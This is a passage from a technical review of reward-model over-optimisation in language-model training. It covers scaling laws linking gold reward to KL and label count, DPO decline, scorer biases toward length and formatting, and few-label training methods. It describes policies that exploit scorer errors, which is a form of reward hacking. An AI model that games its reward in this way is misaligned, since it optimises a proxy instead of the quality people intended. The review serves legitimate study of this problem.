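For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is even more sensitive to the coefficients. With α at 1, changing β from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 106 nats to 20. A developer also can't use the same KL limit for both methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. In reinforcement learning, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with log n. Much of the movement in reinforcement learning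 has no effect on either reward.

Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for PPO and best-of-n looked similar, although PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that people judged PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good when their average proxy rewards were equal.

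Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold reward, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

### Fewer labels and the threshold near 2,000

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels, using a scorer with 12 million parameters for the reinforcement-learning runs and every combination of scorer size and label count for best-of-n. More labels gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. α and β followed a clean curve as the scorer's size changed, but not as the number of labels changed. The formulas therefore describe the shape of the rise and fall, but a developer with M labels cannot use them to predict where the peak will be.

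Gao and colleagues found that scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences at close to chance, and that optimising against them produced little gold reward. Above that threshold, scorers of every size improved with more comparisons, the larger ones generally faster. Larger scorers did not start improving with many fewer comparisons than smaller ones. This finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artefact of their setup.

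Training the scorer for extra passes over the same 2,000 comparisons barely lowered its loss and did not raise the gold reward after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 comparisons raised that reward substantially.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two scorers with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reach that loss through more labels or a larger model. If so, a developer with few labels could partly compensate by using a larger scorer.

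### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address the missing link between M and the gain. They reduce the problem to choosing from a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool into candidate answers. Someone compares M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come. The policy then picks a candidate and may differ by K nats, on average, from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. However the developer uses the labels, the average gain over the starting policy satisfies

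gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof finds one limit from the movement K and another from the labels, and the lower of the two applies.

The starting policy picks without regard to reward, so the reward of its choice is a normal draw. By a standard inequality from information theory, moving the policy by K nats can then raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit from K of σ√(2K).

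The labels limit optimisation because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only the average reward. About 2pM of the compared responses are candidates for the current prompt. Even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for prompts with no good compared candidate.

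A developer can come close to this ceiling. M comparisons can cover every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. If K allows it, picking the highest-ranked candidate gains roughly σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). Because log √M is half of log M, this gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling for large M. Aouad and colleagues prove that the result keeps the same form with noisy labels, because counting each response's wins recovers nearly the same ranking given enough comparisons.

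In this theory, over-optimisation never lowers the gold reward. The scorer in the proof gives each response its expected reward given the labels, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score, and the expected proxy reward equals the expected gold reward. The theorem therefore explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it can fall. Aouad and colleagues recommend keeping K close to log(pM) because moving the policy further risks exploiting the scorer's errors. That risk comes from real scorers, which can rate an unfamiliar output far above average on little evidence.

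### Why the ceiling gives no budget in nats

At best-of-16, K is 1.84 nats and the ceiling is 1.92σ, slightly above the 1.77σ that a perfect scorer would achieve. If every response could answer every prompt (p = 1), 1,000 labels would allow a gain of at most 3.90σ, and 10,000 labels would raise that ceiling by 14%, to 4.45σ.

The result changes for smaller values of p. The table gives the KL at which the labels, rather than the policy's movement, begin to limit the gain, and the n for which best-of-n sampling has about the same KL.

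| p | 1,000 labels: KL limit | Best-of-n | Ceiling | 10,000 labels: KL limit | Best-of-n | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 nats | 5,400 | 3.90σ | 9.9 nats | 54,000 | 4.45σ |
| 0.01 | 3.0 nats | 56 | 2.47σ | 5.3 nats | 545 | 3.26σ |
| 0.001 | 1.1 nats | 7 | 1.48σ | 3.0 nats | 56 | 2.47σ |

With 1,000 labels, the limit could be best-of-7 or best-of-5,400, depending on p. How much further labels help also depends on p. At p = 0.001, for example, ten times as many labels raise the limit by 67%.

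Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and developers have no way to calculate it from the data. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. In their model, a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it. A neural scorer scores new responses by features they share with old ones, so a comparison of two proofs may help it score a third proof but not a poem. Because the benefit depends on the response being scored, no single fraction can describe it.

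The bound is more useful for scaling up from a known point. When pM is large, ten times as many labels raise the limit on K by 2.3 nats under the ceiling, or by 1.15 nats under the construction that ranks √(2M) responses. Suppose human checks show that the gold reward peaks at best-of-32 with 2,000 labels. With 20,000 labels of the same kind, the theory would put the new peak between best-of-100 and best-of-320. The developer would still have to check this with people, because the published fits cover only the peak's height, not where it occurs.

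### The measured peaks

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and proxy scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena and used a 4-billion-parameter model to write 600 responses to each, which they paired into 300 comparisons. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and trained each proxy for one pass over its data. They then evaluated the scorers on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-n and exponential reweighting toward high-scoring responses. The reweighting imitates the result of perfectly optimised reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Some runs used the gold scorer's exact preferences, and others used noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the exact ones.

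For each scorer, the researchers recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimisation. They then fitted four curves, each with a free starting level and slope, to these peak rewards at ten values of M. The table below shows the share of variation (R²) that each curve explained in four of the ten settings.

| Scorer size, labels, method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
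| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They separate √log M from log M much less clearly. With the smallest scorer, log M fitted about as well as √log M in all four settings, and slightly better in the two with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger scorers with exact labels, but did not distinguish the curves for the 1.7-billion-parameter scorer with noisy labels and reweighting. If the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 labels, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. For planning within that range, a developer can assume each tenfold increase in labels adds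 roughly the same amount of gold reward.

Because the starting level and slope are free parameters, the fits support the shape of the theory but not its absolute values. The normal distribution is also only an approximation. In the four prompts the researchers examined, the gold rewards had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, so there is less to gain from a long search than the theory assumes.

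More important for practice, the researchers chose the amount of optimisation for each scorer by looking at the gold reward, so the results show what a developer could gain by knowing exactly when to stop. A developer with 1,000 human labels would have to set some of them aside to find this out.

### Conflicting results below 2,000 labels

Gao and colleagues found that scorers learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, whereas Aouad and colleagues' curve runs smoothly down to 600. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the scorer at 600 comparisons had barely begun training. Each training batch held 600 comparisons, so this scorer received only one update, and at 300 comparisons per prompt, its data covered only two prompts. The fitted curve also has a free starting level, so it could pass through a gain near zero at M = 600 as easily as through a large one.

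A developer with 600 labels would probably spread them over hundreds of prompts and might make several passes over them. The newer study did not test this, so its smallest datasets could understate what well-chosen labels can do. On the other hand, its policies could only select or reweight responses that a fixed model had already written. PPO can move to outputs that the starting model would almost never produce, where a scorer trained on few labels is least reliable. Gao and colleagues did train policies, but their reinforcement-learning runs with different label counts used only a 12-million-parameter scorer, which is tiny by current standards.

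Stronger starting models seem to lower the threshold. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaces the full scorer with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and trains policies on the probe's labels. The policies began to improve once the probe had about 100 gold labels. On HH-RLHF, a probe trained on 500 labels gave better policies than DPO on 1,000 of the original labels, but DPO had overtaken it by 2,500 labels. A probe may need so few labels because it has far fewer weights to fit than a scorer made by retraining the whole model. The probe only labelled pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how hard a developer could optimise against its scores.

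### What a count of labels leaves out

Two datasets of the same size can support different amounts of optimisation, depending on which pairs they contain. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) compares ways of building pairs from N generated responses, such as pairing the best with a random one. The scorer was a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters and a new linear layer. It was as accurate with 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 as with 8,192 at N = 2.

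This fourfold saving would hold for human labelling only if people can spot the best response at a glance or a cheaper model can narrow down the responses first. Here an existing scorer supplied the preferences with almost no effort. A person would need at least 15 pairwise judgments to find the best of 16 responses, so 2,048 such pairs could take more than 30,000 judgments.

Choosing pairs while the policy trains may save more labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both scorer and policy as new preferences arrived and used the scorer's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a conventional method that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. They also expect one million labels to match a billion used conventionally, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. The measured result means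 that a formula based only on M can misestimate the number of labels a project needs by a factor of ten.

Adding labels of uncertain quality may not improve the scorer. In experiments with a pool of 16 million preference pairs, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports minimal gains from adding uncurated pairs, while accuracy kept improving with pairs curated by people and language models. Correcting pairs that the curation process had rejected as wrong also helped.

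How much a scorer gains from more data and a larger model also depends on the kind of judgment. *WorldPM* (2025) describes scorers of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on about 15 million human preferences from public forums. The scorers got steadily better at detecting deceptive answers as data and model size increased, and the larger ones also improved on questions with definite answers. Neither more data nor larger models produced a clear trend on subjective preferences from small groups of people or from AI systems.

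Stiennon and colleagues' steady gain of 1.1 points per doubling need not contradict this, even though the quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste. They trained and tested their scorers on judgments from the same labellers, whom they had taught to apply shared criteria. Forum votes come from many communities with different tastes, so a scorer may learn little from millions of them about what one particular group prefers. A developer who wants a policy to suit such a group can't assume that a large dataset from other people will make up for having only a few hundred of the group's own labels.

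## Choosing and training a scorer with few labels

A developer with a small set of comparisons can train a scorer on them, use a scorer that someone else trained on other people's labels, or train the policy directly on the comparisons with DPO. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities act as the scorer, and further training can still make the outputs worse even though there is no separate scorer that could be wrong.

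### Over-optimisation in DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, noted a slight decline in performance in one experiment and left open whether over-optimisation caused it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

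With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Policies with a loose constraint reached their highest win rates after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well.

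Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss that constrains the policy too little. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two labelled outputs change relative to each other. The ratio between them grows tenfold if training doubles the chosen output's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a fifth, or if it halves the chosen output's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a twentieth. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, both outputs lose probability to other outputs, which labellers may never have compared.

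A falling probability for the preferred outputs can be harmless. Developers usually start DPO from a policy already trained on those outputs, so almost any change to the policy lowers the probability of those outputs. In these experiments, the win rate first improved as that probability fell, and only later declined.

The smallest models moved furthest and got worse almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. A likely reason is that DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs widens, whereas IPO penalises any departure from a fixed gap. A penalty on length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

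Among policies of the same size, neither the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward nor the training loss had a discernible relation to the win rate, so the usual training statistics gave no warning of the decline. Training without a separate scorer therefore still requires measuring quality along the way. Rafailov and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so their results don't show how much sooner a policy trained on 1,000 comparisons would decline.

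### Implicit and separate scorers on unfamiliar outputs

DPO's implicit scorer does especially badly on unfamiliar outputs. Razin and colleagues found that it relies more heavily on exact words than a separate scorer does. Yet a developer can train both scorers on the same data, with the same loss and from the same language model, so that they differ only in how they compute the reward.

The formula for the implicit reward suggests an explanation. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens too:

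r(x, y) = β × sum over tokens of log[π(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far)] + a term that depends only on x

When the reward is computed from the policy's own token probabilities, training has to make a preferred answer's tokens more likely to raise its reward. A paraphrase with different tokens benefits only if the same weight changes also make those tokens more likely. A separate scorer computes its score from the hidden representation of the whole text, and the representations of an answer and its paraphrase are often close together.

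Poor generalisation under distribution shift matters most when labels are few. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) examines this weakness in DPO, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as the main drawback of DPO's simplicity.

### What a borrowed scorer brings with it

A public scorer needs no labels from the developer, and its makers may have trained it on tens of thousands of comparisons. It predicts the preferences of whoever supplied those comparisons. A language model annotated UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of almost 98,000 samples, so a scorer trained on it learns people's preferences only where that model shares them. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that language models used as annotators often favour long answers and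 text like their own.

Scorers that do well on public benchmarks can still have such biases. Liu and colleagues list three public scorers that ranked 92.5% to 93.8% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a general test, but only 46.6%, 53.0% and 54.9% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answers are elaborate. The better of the team's own ordinary scorers got 49.8% on the hard pairs, so using a public scorer offered no clear advantage on this weakness.

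A scorer's judgments also depend on the language model it was built from. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) trained ordinary scorers from several base models with the same procedure. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, the scorer built on Mistral-7B ranked 68.1% of pairs correctly and the one built on LLaMA3-8B ranked 64.3%. On UltraFeedback the order reversed, with 65.5% for Mistral and 67.5% for LLaMA. The labels leave much of the scorer undetermined, and its scores then depend on features the base model learned before it saw any preferences. These accuracy figures don't measure which opinions or styles a base model favours, so the developer has to check for those separately.

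A developer can also borrow only the representation. Pan and colleagues, for example, kept a public scorer frozen, so its weights did not change during training, and fitted a small network to the hidden representation (or *embedding*) that the scorer computes for each text. The new network learns from the developer's own labels but can use only the features that the borrowed model supplies.

### Fitting fewer weights and explaining the task

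With 1,000 comparisons, retraining the whole language model may gain little over training a small network on top of a frozen one. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, compared the two using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each scorer picked the best of 16 responses, and a separate public scorer rated the chosen responses to give the gold reward. On HH-RLHF, full retraining reached 1.49 and the small network 1.43. On Reddit summaries, the small network did better, at 0.78 against 0.69. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, did worst on both, at 1.28 and 0.57.

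An ordinary scorer must also learn from the labels that its task is to judge answers. Xue puts an instruction in front of each prompt and answer, such as a request to assess whether the reasoning is logical and consistent. During training, Xue chooses one of ten instructions at random. In use, the scorer averages its scores over six of these instructions, and over 12 runs of the final layer with different parts of that layer switched off at random.

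With 500 comparisons from HH-RLHF, this method raised pairwise accuracy by 9 points over an ordinary scorer. The gain shrank as the number of labels grew. With LLaMA3-8B on the cleaned dataset, most of the improvement came from the instruction, which raised accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0%. All the averaging combined added another 2.5 points, and scoring with six instructions took six times as much compute.

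The comparison may overstate the instruction's benefit. Xue trained the language model's weights at a learning rate 500 times lower than the new layer's, so an ordinary scorer's representation could adapt little to the task. But the instruction takes almost no effort to try, and it also improved two other scorer-training methods when Xue added it to them.

### Restraining extreme scores

The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so a scorer can reduce it by increasing the norm of the hidden representation h for some outputs. Hong and colleagues trace poor generalisation to an excessive spread in these norms, with accuracy rising on familiar data but falling on new prompts or on responses from new models.

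Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. This fixes the zero point that the Bradley–Terry model leaves free and discourages isolated extreme scores. It limits the gap between the two scores in a pair only indirectly, because scores of 10 and −10 also sum to zero.

Hong and colleagues tested their penalty on extreme scores with familiar prompts and responses, new prompts, responses from new models, and new prompts combined with new models. It did better than ordinary training in all four settings. On difficult preference tasks, 8-billion-parameter scorers trained with the penalty beat the best earlier scorers of that size by more than 5%. They were trained on large, carefully selected datasets, so the gain may differ with a few hundred labels. The penalty also can't determine which of two rules is right when the labels fit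 both.

Yang and colleagues (2024) regularise the scorer's hidden representation to help it generalise. Xue groups this method with several others that are often complex and hard to apply.

### Making new pairs without new text

Tao and colleagues enlarge a small labeled set by generating artificial pairs of embeddings. They train a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each embedding into 16 numbers and reconstruct it from them. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstruction produces a new embedding close to the original. The new embedding keeps the original's label, so a variant of a preferred response counts as preferred.

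Adding artificial embeddings to 1,000 HH-RLHF comparisons raised the gold reward of best-of-16 from 1.43 to 1.94 when it quadrupled the data, and to 2.20 with eight times the data. When the researchers instead generated new responses as text, labeled them with a strong public scorer, and retrained the whole language model, the gold reward reached 1.78 and 1.93 at the same two data sizes. Generating the embeddings took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for the text.

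Tao and colleagues prove that a rebuilt pair keeps its order, up to an error that grows with the noise, the number of compressed dimensions and the autoencoder's own error. A close pair may therefore end up with the wrong label, while a pair with a large quality difference can keep the right one. In the experiments with four times the data, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a gold reward of 1.96. The reward fell to 1.63 at a variance of 0.001, which produced near-copies, and to 1.51 at a variance of 1. Adding noise directly to the embeddings, without the autoencoder, gave little or no benefit.

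With only 100 real comparisons, the method raised the gold reward from 0.68 to 0.93, still well below the 1.43 reached with 1,000 real comparisons and no artificial ones. The artificial comparisons add no human judgments. They can smooth the scores of answers near the labelled ones, but if the longer answer won in most of the real comparisons, it also wins in most of the artificial ones.

### Training around wrong labels

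Copying a pair also copies any mistake in its label. Pan and colleagues try to leave mistaken labels out of training. Their method, SelectiveRM, learns from ratings of single outputs, which the experiments reduced to two classes, and looks for ratings that disagree with those of similar outputs. It uses *optimal transport*, a way of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching a labelled output i to the scorer's prediction for output j is

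Cᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

where z is an output's embedding, r its label, r̂ the scorer's prediction and ℓ the prediction loss. A match is cheap when the outputs are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data, whereas ordinary optimal transport has to match all of it. It leaves out the worst matches, so the labels that fit worst with their neighbours don't affect that update. The method worked best with κ close to the share of correct labels, for example 0.8 if a fifth are wrong.

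Pan and colleagues flipped some labels in three datasets and measured the squared error on clean test data. The method reduced the error from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The margin over the best rival was smaller, as the rival's errors were 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062.

These datasets held between about 28,000 and 118,000 samples. Accuracy improved as the batch size rose from 64 to 512, because the method needs enough similar outputs to distinguish a mistake from an unusual case. With 500 labels, one batch of 512 would contain the entire dataset, and many outputs would have no close neighbour.

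Discarding surprising labels can also remove useful evidence when the dataset is small and lopsided. In the earlier example, only about five of 500 labelled pairs could distinguish accuracy from length. If the scorer has learned to reward length, correct labels on those five pairs will contradict its predictions, and discarding them could remove the only evidence against the wrong rule. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their assumption may fail when errors are systematic.

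### Testing for a bias during training

If developers suspect that the scorer is rewarding length or formatting, they can add training pairs in which that feature doesn't predict the label, as RRM (2025) does. In their method DynaCF, Liu and colleagues instead make *counterfactual* versions of each preferred answer, changing surface features such as verbosity or formatting while trying to keep the content. They use these versions only to decide how much weight to give the original label.

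Let m be the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and m′ the same margin after the change. DynaCF computes

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of changed versions that score below the rejected answer

and gives the original comparison a weight of max(0.1, 1 − s), where μ sets the extra penalty for a reversed ranking. If removing bullet points shrinks the margin from 0.6 to 0.1, then s is 0.5 and the comparison counts half as much. If the margin stays the same, the comparison keeps its full weight.

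The method raised a 4-billion-parameter scorer's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 41.3% to 50.0%, and an 8-billion-parameter scorer's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on the easy pairs barely changed. The smaller scorer no longer tended to score the elaborate wrong answers higher, but its accuracy on the hard pairs was still no better than chance.

Recomputing the weights throughout training gave the best result. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. Testing a scorer before it has learned a shortcut can't reveal which comparisons will teach it one.

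Simple rules produce the changed answers, so the developer has to name the features in advance, and a rule may accidentally remove useful content. Down-weighting also shrinks the effective size of the dataset. If half of 500 comparisons count at a tenth of their normal weight, the total weight falls to that of 275 full-weight comparisons. That may be worthwhile if the scorer learns the right scoring rule from the full-weight pairs, but Liu and colleagues did not test sets this small.

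### Asking people for their reasons

A comparison records which output won but not why. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to the label and use it to steer the scorer away from features that match the preference only by coincidence.

Their scorer turns a robot's movement τ into an embedding φ(τ). A frozen language model turns the task description into an embedding θ and the reason into an embedding ψ. The ordinary reward is φ(τ) · θ. The method splits it into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

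r∥ = (φ(τ) · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖², and r⊥ = φ(τ) · θ − r∥

The method trains r∥, the part of the reward that the reason describes, on the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The stricter of its two versions adds the penalty (r⊥(τ₁) − r⊥(τ₂))², which pushes the remainder, r⊥, to be equal for the two movements, so the difference between winner and loser has to come from r∥. A further term keeps the scorer from putting its whole reward into r∥.

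In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colours, so a scorer relying on colour would prefer the wrong cube. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly after the swap. The baseline is an ordinary scorer trained on both tasks.

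| Task | Training | 200 comparisons per task | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | Labels only | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| | Labels and reasons, strict version | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| | Labels and reasons, looser version | 54.7% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 79.3% |
| Placing | Labels only | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| | Labels and reasons, strict version | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
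| | Labels and reasons, looser version | 77.3% | 79.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |

For picking, 200 comparisons with reasons gave a better scorer than 2,000 without. The benefit depends on how training uses the reason. The looser version, which only encourages the part along the reason to account for most of the difference, did no better than the baseline on picking with 200 or 500 comparisons. A simpler method that trained a separate score for the reason helped little with 1,000 comparisons, reaching 62.0% on picking and 80.0% on placing.

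People may not need to explain every choice. With 1,000 comparisons per task and reasons for only a quarter of them, the strict version still correctly ranked 78.3% of the picking pairs and 94.0% of the placing pairs. Varying the wording of the reasons improved the results slightly.

The words "the cube is larger" do not by themselves identify which of the scorer's inputs measures size. Much of the benefit probably comes from using the same reason in both tasks. Red goes with winning in one task and with losing in the other, so a consistent preference about colour can't explain both sets of labels, but one about size can. If a developer has only one task, and two features always occur together in it, a stated reason may not be enough to separate them.

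Hwang and colleagues also tested cases with several possible reasons. In one, the background colour of a video predicted the labels during training, but the relationship then reversed. In a pushing task, an ordinary scorer trained on a single task ranked 23.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the strict version of the method and 79.3% for the looser version. The strict penalty works best when one reason explains nearly every choice, because it also suppresses legitimate differences that the reason doesn't cover.

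In all these experiments, a program generated the labels and the reasons from the true reward. People's reasons can be vague, incomplete or mistaken. For example, someone who prefers an answer partly for its length may sincerely say it was clearer. The researchers have not tested the method on language models, where the relevant features are harder to isolate than the size of a cube.

### Which gains reached a policy

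Higher scorer accuracy is useful only if the policy improves too, and there is less evidence that it does. DynaCF's results cover only the scorer. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy, so a policy might still exploit a feature that their rules did not change.

Xue trained a policy with PPO. The policy and scorer each had 1.5 billion parameters, and the gold scorer was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. With an ordinary scorer, the gold reward rose and then fell, but with the instruction-based scorer it kept rising over the run. The very weak KL penalty made this a demanding test. However, the test used the AlpacaFarm dataset, not the 500-label set on which accuracy had improved most. The shared model family could also hide errors that the trained and gold scorers share.

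Hong and colleagues trained a policy with RLOO, another reinforcement-learning method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the policy's win rate rose by 7% while its outputs became 40% shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the improvement.

Pan and colleagues tested their scorer for noisy labels by training policies on PKU-SafeRLHF with GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same prompt. Another language model judged how safe the responses were. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing an ordinary scorer with theirs raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. On two other tests, the score rose from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. These gains are modest compared with the drop in the scorer's squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF, which was more than a third.

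Tao and colleagues ran the language-model test that began with the fewest labels. They trained a scorer on 1,000 comparisons and artificial pairs made from them, used it to pick the best of 16 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and fine-tuned a model on the selected responses. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained with the text-based method in 61% of comparisons. One round of best-of-16 selection optimizes against the scorer much less than a long PPO run does, so the result doesn't show how reliable the scorer would be under reinforcement learning.

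Robots trained with the reason-based scorers succeeded more often than those trained with ordinary ones. Hwang and colleagues report up to twice the success on a task that the scorers had not seen in training. They also found a correlation of 0.92 between a scorer's accuracy under changed conditions and the policy's success, whereas Rafailov and colleagues found no such relation in their DPO experiments. But the robots learned from recorded movements, so they had less opportunity to discover behaviour that the scorer overrates than a policy that generates its own movements. The test of 200 to 2,000 comparisons measured only the scorer's accuracy.

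### A guide by label count and known bias

The number of labels and the developer's knowledge of likely biases together suggest where to start.

| Labels | No specific bias suspected | A likely bias named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Compare a borrowed scorer with a small network fitted to a frozen model; add an evaluation instruction | Record a reason for some labels; include pairs in which the biased feature and quality disagree |
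| About 1,000 to 2,000 | Keep the model frozen at first; try artificial embeddings | Do the same, and check the scorer on pairs that reverse the bias |
| Several thousand | Retrain the whole scorer and keep it only if it beats the frozen version; restrain extreme scores | Add counterfactual pairs, or reweight the labels during training |
| Tens of thousands | Filter out labels that conflict with similar examples | Correct the bias before filtering, so that the filter doesn't remove the evidence against it |

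The boundaries are approximate, and no experiment has compared all these methods on one dataset. The advice for a few hundred labels is based mainly on measurements of scorer accuracy, and the evidence for recording reasons comes only from simulated robots. For text, collecting pairs that break the suspected correlation is safer than recording reasons, because such pairs give any training method evidence against the wrong rule.

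A borrowed scorer makes most sense when the developer's users want roughly what the scorer's original labellers wanted. If the users are a specialised group, even a few hundred labels from them may show that the scorer ranks outputs by the wrong standard.

DPO is a useful baseline at any of these sizes because it needs no separate scorer. With few labels, a developer should save several versions of the policy during the first pass over the data and compare their outputs directly, since the last version may not be the best.

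## Using the scorer to label more training data

A language model can write any number of answers, so unlabelled pairs require little more than computing time. In pseudo-labelling, the developer trains a scorer on the gold labels and uses it to label these new pairs. The developer then keeps all of the pseudo-labels or only some, often those with the widest score gaps, and trains on them alongside the gold labels. This training may produce a better policy, or a new scorer that labels the pairs again. Pseudo-labels come from the scorer, unlike the labels on the artificial embeddings described earlier, which come from gold pairs.

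The procedure is circular unless some pseudo-labels are filtered out. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* that keeping every pseudo-label would produce a scorer no better than the first. Keeping only the confident ones can help if they are mostly correct and cover kinds of text missing from the gold labels, because the next scorer can then learn features that also help with harder pairs.

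### How wrong labels enter and why they stay

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 1,000 gold labels and 20,000 unlabelled pairs, and the scorer ranks 75% of those pairs correctly. Keeping all the pseudo-labels puts 5,000 wrong labels into training, five for every gold label. If the scorer is right 90% of the time on the 30% of pairs where it is most confident, keeping only those pairs leaves 6,000 pseudo-labels, 600 of them wrong.

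The filter has removed 4,400 errors, but the 600 that remain tend to come from consistent biases in the scorer rather than random error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the filter's 80% confidence threshold corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points between the two scores. When two answers are close in quality, a small random error can reverse their order, but the gap stays small, so the filter discards the pair. A scorer that overrates length by 0.2 points per 100 words adds 1.4 points to an answer that is 700 words longer, so that pair passes the filter even if the two answers are equally good.

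Random errors partly cancel in training, but errors that all favour long answers train the next scorer to favour length. Suppose the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 990 of the 1,000 gold pairs, so only ten pairs show that accuracy matters more than length. If all 600 wrong pseudo-labels favour a longer, less accurate answer, and no pseudo-label favours a shorter, more accurate one, the next scorer trains on 600 pairs that favour length over accuracy and ten that favour accuracy over length. It will probably favour length more confidently, and more wrongly labelled pairs of this kind will pass the filter in the next round.

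The scorer's confidence also grows because the pairs it ranked get the same kind of label as gold pairs in the next round. If it ranked a pair with 82% confidence, training on that label pushes its confidence towards 100%, whether or not the ranking was correct. High confidence in the second round therefore comes partly from the first round's guesses.

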